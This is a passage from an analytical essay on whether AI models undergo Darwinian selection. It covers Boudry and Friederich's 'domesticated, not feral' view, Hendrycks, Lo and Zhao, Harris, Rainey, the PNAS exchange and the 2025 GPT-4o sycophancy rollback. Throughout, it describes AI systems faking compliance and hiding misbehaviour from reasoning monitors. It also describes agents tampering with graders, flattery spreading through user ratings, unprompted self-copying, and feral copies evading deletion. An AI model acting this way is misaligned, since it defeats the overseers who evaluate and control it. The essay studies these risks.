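Still, the argument from rare failures shows only that domesticated AI can be dangerous. A fault that never appears in testing can't influence which model the testers choose, so their choice neither removes nor favours it. Selection favours bad behaviour only if the behaviour, or something that causes it, affects the choice.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection can apply even when people do the choosing, because selecting against deception may only hide it. Trainers reward an AI for saying what they believe is true, so if it knows more than they do, they will sometimes reward it for repeating their mistakes. Boudry and Friederich answer that this argument is circular, because an AI that conceals its selfishness to survive must already be selfish. They add that the process would be Darwinian only if deception built up over many generations without designers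 noticing and selecting against it.

The charge of circularity is fair against an AI that plots, but not against one that merely pleases its evaluators, because a tendency to agree with people can spread without any motive behind it. Lo and Zhao show mathematically that imperfect evaluation can favour the appearance of good behaviour even without deliberate deception. In their model, people restrict AI systems they judge to be working only to replicate themselves. Real compliance succeeds only if the penalties are strong enough to deter open non-compliance, but not so strong that faking or evasion works better.

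A penalty can be too strong. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that evaluators wrongly penalise 10% of the systems that really comply and catch only 5% of the fakes, which are better suited to the test. A stronger penalty would then put the compliant systems at a greater disadvantage to the fakes.

| Behaviour | Cost before penalties | Chance of a penalty | Total cost if the penalty is 2 | If it is 10 | If it is 30 |
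|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real compliance | 2 | 10% | 2.2 | 3 | 5 |
| Faked compliance | 3 | 5% | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| No compliance | 0 | 80% | 1.6 | 8 | 24 |

With a penalty of 2, the best strategy is to ignore the rules. With a penalty of 10, it is to comply, and with a penalty of 30, it is to fake compliance. Making the penalty too harsh therefore encourages faking, a problem that better evaluation would solve.

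Lo and Zhao mention a similar effect from an actual experiment. When researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, strong pressure led the models to hide the misbehaviour and keep doing it. This happened within training, so it is evidence about how models respond to penalties, not about selection between models.

### The GPT-4o update

A case from 2025 involved both training and selection. On April 25 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

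Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

In the Price equation, the reward from users' ratings counts as part of transmission, because it changed the new version relative to its parent. The trial with users, the release and the withdrawal count as selection between versions. Users' approval increased flattery at both stages, first by making the model more flattering and then by helping the flattering version replace its predecessor.

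This is difficult to reconcile with Boudry's claim that a deployed chatbot's future propagation doesn't depend at all on how well it deceives anyone. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o wasn't trying to deceive people, but OpenAI decided whether to run many more copies of it based partly on its success with trial users. Hendrycks had warned in 2023 that this style of training could produce models that tell users what they want to hear.

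The withdrawal supports Boudry and Friederich's view. Designers noticed an unwanted trait and, despite the competition, removed that version within days. But this case was unusually easy because the flattery was blatant enough for users to complain publicly. A model only slightly more flattering than its predecessor might have pleased the same trial users and stayed in service, and several such steps could add up to the gradual change that Boudry and Friederich consider unlikely.

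### Formal models

In April 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen asked for a formal model to settle such questions. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he complained that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without one, although biology and economics have many such models. Cowen wanted any model to assume that people will, at least at first, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them. He also wanted it to assume that people can give AIs contracts that tie rewards to results, as employers do with staff they can't watch all day. If the AIs did no work at all, people would stop investing in them. Cowen offered both assumptions as reasons to doubt the pessimism, though the GPT-4o update shows that pleasing people can itself be a problem.

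Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, divides control between people and machines. AIs design their own descendants, while people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive, and that amount is the AI's fitness. People can refuse to run a design, but they can't control which designs an AI proposes. If y_n(t) is the quantity of program n at time t, f_m the fitness of program m, and Q_nm the probability that m proposes n as its successor, then

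y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t).

In biology, a theorem of Ronald Fisher's guarantees that without mutation, a population's mean fitness never falls and rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. Harris shows that this need not hold when AIs design their successors. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs a single successor that is worse than itself. Mean fitness then falls even though people control all the computing power, because they have no better programs to run.

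A program's long-run success depends on how well its whole line of descendants does. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's line is three times the size of B's. After three generations, B's line is ahead by 4 to 3, and it keeps doubling. Someone who allocated computing power by looking only at the current generation would miss B's later advantage.

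Harris then adds a condition under which fitness does rise. Every AI must have a fixed minimum chance of producing a faithful copy of itself that then produces only faithful copies. These copies preserve every good design, and the best of them outgrow the rest. If fitness also has an upper bound, the population's mean fitness converges to the highest value that any line of designs can reach or approach. A weaker condition, that every AI has some minimum chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, isn't enough, because mean fitness can then keep rising and falling forever.

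Whether high fitness is desirable depends on the criteria people use. Harris considers the case where an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success at deceiving evaluators. Assuming the two evolve independently, he proves that under the same conditions both rise to their maximum.

In an invented example, an AI with capability 7 and deception 3 has a fitness of 10 and beats an honest AI with capability 8. If both reproduce faithfully, the ratio of deceptive to honest AIs grows by a quarter in each generation. A deceptive line that starts at 1% of the population exceeds half after 21 generations. A later design with capability 8 and deception 3 would beat both. Selection in this model therefore favors capability as well as deception, and people may see AI getting steadily more useful while it also gets better at fooling them. Evaluators could cancel the first deceptive line's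 advantage over the honest one by catching a fifth of its members in each generation and giving them no computing power.

Harris proposes allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, and keeping fitness bounded. This would remove the advantage of deceiving human judges, but he admits that AIs could still exploit flaws in the scoring. Lo and Zhao describe an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Objective criteria are also hard to find for qualities such as tact or honest advice, which GPT-4o's users needed.

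A good average would not be enough either if a single bad program could do unlimited harm. Harris shows that expected utility can then be catastrophic even as nearly the whole population approaches maximum fitness. This result expresses Müller and colleagues' worry about rare failures mathematically.

The model leaves out communication and coalitions among AIs. It also leaves out merging designs and reusing parts of earlier systems, both of which developers already do. Finally, people in the model don't change their criteria in response to what the AIs do. That last omission matters most for the dispute with Boudry and Friederich, who rely on designers to notice bad traits and respond, as OpenAI did.

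Lo and Zhao do let people respond, by directing their support towards AIs that have helped them. But this takes effort, and people who make no effort share in the benefits. When everyone benefits equally, selection among the people favours those who make no effort. Careful choosing can survive if it also brings the chooser some private benefit and enough people already do it to influence how the AIs behave.

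## Checking who controls the copying

People do the copying in nearly all the examples so far. A common objection to Hendrycks is that this rules out natural selection, because animals reproduce themselves and AI models don't. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* describes a meeting at which the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The essay argues that computers can't do this unless they learn to replicate "completely without human intervention" and keep getting better at it.

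That may be true of succeeding humans, but the essay's own definition of Darwinian evolution requires only heritable variants that differ in how well they replicate. Selection doesn't require individuals to copy themselves, although who controls the copying greatly affects the outcome.

### Viruses, vines and models

A retrovirus such as HIV can't make another virus by itself. When it infects a cell, its genetic sequence enters the cell's DNA. The cell later transcribes the sequence back into RNA and builds the proteins for new virus particles. Apart from accidental recycling, no part of the new virus belonged to the old one. Yet retroviruses reliably pass on small variations, and they clearly evolve. Godfrey-Smith uses them to reject the philosopher James Griesemer's view that parents must contribute material to their offspring, arguing that it's enough for the parent to determine the offspring's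 structure.

Godfrey-Smith calls things that reproduce using outside machinery "scaffolded" reproducers. Genes are another example, since a strand of DNA on a glass slide wouldn't copy itself without the cell's molecular machinery, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out. *Why did some viruses evolve to be giants while others did not?* draws a similar contrast between cells, which it calls "reproducers" because every cell comes physically from an earlier one, and viruses, which it calls "replicators" because they need only the information in their genomes to propagate and evolve. Model weights are like viruses in this respect, because the file determines what the copy is like and the servers do the copying.

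It makes no difference whether the outside machinery includes people. Growers have propagated Pinot meunier, a champagne grape, from cuttings for hundreds of years. It differs from its close relative Pinot noir by a mutation in one layer of cells, which makes the plant smaller and the grapes ripen earlier. Pollen and ovules grow from a different layer, so the vine can't pass the mutation on through its seeds, and these traits are heritable only because people take cuttings.

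Other ways of making a model are harder to classify. Godfrey-Smith also discusses prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease, which cause other proteins of the same kind to misfold. He finds this "very dubious" as a case of reproduction, because the prion only reshapes a protein that already exists, and in only one respect. Distillation into an existing model, where a developer trains a finished chatbot on another chatbot's answers, looks rather similar. If the trained chatbot becomes more flattering as a result, the other has passed on a trait, but it's doubtful whether it has reproduced.

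### Persistence without descent

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey writes that today's language models broadly fit a pattern he calls "persistence without descent". Developers retrain and update them, so improvements accumulate, but the models don't reproduce independently. They can still change the conditions under which humans evolve. In a preprint of the paper, he wrote that beaver dams, termite mounds and cities also alter selection without forming new Darwinian populations, because each "must be rebuilt".

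Rainey's main question is whether humans and AI could together become a new kind of individual, as two ancient microbes did when they formed the first complex cell. That requires much more than Lewontin's conditions do. If "independently" meant "without outside machinery", it would also exclude viruses. But Rainey's distinction is useful for deciding whether a model family has descendants.

The answer depends on how the developer makes new versions. If a company trained every version from scratch and reused nothing from the last one, no version would inherit anything from the one before, just as a beaver's new dam inherits nothing from its old one. If a company updates one model and retires the old version, the new version does inherit from the old, but each model has exactly one successor, so differences in fitness can't arise within the line. This is close to what Rainey describes. Godfrey-Smith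 notes that some biologists prefer the term "multiplication", which makes clear that reproduction is more than replacement.

IBM's granite-3.1, by contrast, has 146 recorded descendants on Hugging Face. Most of the models derived directly from it have no descendants of their own, but some do, so the family branches as a population does. The running copies of a chatbot also multiply, even if the company releases only one version at a time. Rainey's description therefore fits some product lines, but not AI models in general.

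### Going feral

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. By this criterion, which Boudry and Friederich adopt, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. Animals that regain control of their reproduction have gone feral. An AI system would go feral if it began copying itself without human supervision. Its copies could then evolve if they also had a source of heritable variation.

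When people do the copying, a trait spreads because it makes people want more copies, or because it comes with something else that does. Once a program copies itself, any trait that produces more copies can spread, including skill at avoiding deletion. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about this case. They expect that AIs that reproduced freely and competed for computing time and money over many generations would seek dominance and resist people who tried to switch them off.

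Escape wouldn't produce such AIs immediately. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, explains that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, though many have gone feral anyway. An escaped model would start with the habits it learned in training, and it would need to get chips and electricity, which somebody else had been paying for.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that selection wouldn't necessarily be blind if humans lost control. AIs that understood their own situation could plan their successors, choosing which features to keep. They question why a superintelligent AI would submit to "a bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution".

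This is plausible for one AI without rivals. If there were many AIs, each could plan its own successors without any of them planning which lines survived. Boudry and Friederich accept the equivalent point about companies, whose competition can lead to results that no company intended. Planning also protects people only if the planners care about them, so a carefully designed successor could be as dangerous as an evolved one.

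Human control could also weaken without any AI escaping. Companies vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making became part of an AI system that people could copy into a new company. Competition might then favour the combinations of business and AI that gave rise to the most new companies, and those businesses would tend to keep the employees who complied with the system. People would still start every copy, but it would be hard to tell whether they were selecting the AI or it was selecting them.

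### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper on "evolvable AI" in the journal PNAS. They contrasted the breeder scenario, which amounts to domestication, with an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and humans gradually lose control. According to the abstract, as reprinted by The Living Library, selfish replication in the second scenario reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, "even in very simple systems". One of their examples is Tierra, a contained digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Tierra has produced parasites, and parasites of those parasites.

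Boudry replied in July with a letter titled "Domesticated, not feral". He accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called the paper's assessment of how close it is "overstated". He had made the case at greater length in May in a Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, writing that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction".

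Part of the disagreement is about how to classify current methods. Müller and colleagues thought that some, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, were moving towards the ecosystem scenario. That system picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests the result. Boudry objects that people chose the tests, which involve fixing bugs and solving coding problems, and that the scores largely determine which agents have offspring. That does make it breeding, but software does everything after people choose the tests, so a flaw in the tests could affect many generations before anyone checked.

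They also disagree about models that anyone can download. Müller and colleagues find the result "less like husbandry and more like ecology" because so many users, hobbyists and competitors shape which versions spread. Boudry answers that domestication has usually had many breeders. Thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs, often without meaning to, and their different preferences led to variety. This is a good reply for traits on which users differ, but not for traits that nearly everyone rewards. Those could be harmless, like running on a cheap computer, or less so, like flattery.

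The most important dispute is about intelligence. Farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have little to do with how easily the animals can be controlled. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that this makes systems more able and more likely to deceive people and escape. Boudry points to chess programs, which now far surpass every grandmaster and are no harder to control than they used to be. He is right that ability doesn't automatically bring a desire to escape. But skill at writing software and running computers might help a system evade its operator in a way that skill at chess doesn't.

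In their reply, Müller and colleagues appealed to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They argued that because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They also cited tests in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases without explicit prompting or authorisation. They acknowledged that this ability isn't a result of evolution, but said it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

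The tests show that AI systems can copy themselves. They aren't evidence of selection, because the copies are identical and selection requires copies that differ. To demonstrate selection, Müller and colleagues would need to show that the copies meet all three of Lewontin's conditions.

Boudry rejects the appeal to precaution because it ignores the benefits people lose by restricting a technology. He blames it for tens of thousands of premature deaths from air pollution, which nuclear power could have prevented. Even so, he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. His objection hardly applies to such a ban, because ordinary users would lose little from it. It applies much more to the recommendation, in the institute's summary, that people keep "absolute and complete" centralised control over AI reproduction, which would presumably mean the end of freely downloadable models.

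### Whether people could contain a feral AI

Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to control reproduction select for whatever escapes them, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In an invented example, a million copies of a program are spreading by themselves, along with ten copies of a variant that is harder to find. Both groups double every week. At the end of each week, defenders delete 60% of the ordinary copies but only 20% of the variant copies.

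| Week | Ordinary copies | Hard-to-find copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 10 | 107,374 | 1,100 | 108,474 |
| 17 | 22,518 | 29,515 | 52,033 |
| 24 | 4,722 | 792,282 | 797,004 |

The population falls by 89% in the first ten weeks, so the defenders seem to be winning. By week 17 most of the survivors are hard to find, and by week 24 the population has nearly recovered.

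Control can work without being perfect, however. If the defenders deleted 55% of the hard-to-find copies, that variant would still become a larger share of the population, but its numbers would fall by 10% a week until none were left. Control works if defenders can delete every variant faster than it spreads, including variants that don't exist yet.

Boudry is fairly optimistic about this because of computer viruses, which he considers the closest thing we have to feral AI. Virus writers and defenders have been adapting to each other for decades, and neither side has won a lasting victory, but there has been no true catastrophe. He expects obedient AIs to help hunt down feral ones.

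But most computer viruses have no source of heritable variation, as he and Friederich noted in their paper. Some do change their own code, but in most cases people have to write the improvements. The past few decades are therefore much better evidence of how defenders cope with human hackers than of how they would cope with software that evolved. A feral AI might adapt better than a virus but be worse at hiding. A virus is small and runs on almost any computer, while the most capable models need expensive hardware whose owners would probably notice an intruder.

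Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, which is reassuring as long as AIs need people to run power stations and chip factories. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research stresses that people and AI also draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert resources that people need to survive. It could do so without being especially intelligent, just as the rabies virus manipulates mammals without having any intelligence.

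### Five properties to check

A regulator would need a way to tell whether a system was moving from the breeder scenario towards the ecosystem one. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes checking for five properties. The table applies them to two kinds of system.

| Property | Model served only by its developer | Downloadable agent that rewrites its own memory and tools |
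|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | No, the developer's staff and software start the copies | Only if its tools allow it to start copies, otherwise users do |
| Heritable persistence | Yes for weights, but lessons from use persist only if the developer stores them or trains on them | Yes, if users copy the altered version |
| Variation | Comes mainly from the developer's training | Comes from the agent's own changes as well as its users' |
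| Selection pressure | Strong, from tests, sales and ratings | Strong, if users keep and share the versions they prefer |
| Access to the environment | Whatever the developer provides | Whatever each user allows, possibly a whole computer |

The agent is closer to evolving without human control, but the table doesn't show how close. If a thousand people download it and each copy rewrites its own memory, there will soon be a thousand different agents. If the next thousand users all download the original, those changes will disappear with the copies that made them. If users pass on their altered copies instead, the changes become heritable, and selection can act on them even though no agent has copied itself.

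So a system could have all five properties without evolving, if the properties don't connect. Rana and Singh recognise this when they ask whether the properties form "a functional evolutionary loop". They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of each version's prompts, memories, tools and merged models. They also propose firm limits, such as stopping agents from acquiring cloud computing by themselves or deploying themselves unsupervised, and making sure developers can revoke any variant. Revoking a variant is easy for a developer that runs every copy, but much harder once strangers have downloaded the agent, which is also when the other four properties are most likely to connect.

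### When AI helps to design its successors

A model that never leaves its developer's servers can still help make the next one. Boudry and Friederich wrote that people fully control which AI systems companies develop, select, approve and release, and that GPT-4 wasn't bringing about GPT-5 by itself. But suppose a company's current model led a quarter of the research and development behind the next one, under human supervision.

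The model would then play a substantial part in producing the variation its successors came from. That would weaken the claim that people fully control development, but it wouldn't show that the model decided which models to train, release or retire, or how many copies of each to run. Similarly, a kennel owner could let an assistant plan a quarter of the matings and still have the final say.

How much control that final say gives people depends on which designs they can choose from and how carefully they check the work. In Harris's model, people can refuse any design but can choose only among those the AIs propose. If the company's staff began approving its AI model's proposals without examining them, the AI model would gain control over its successors even though it still led only a quarter of the research.
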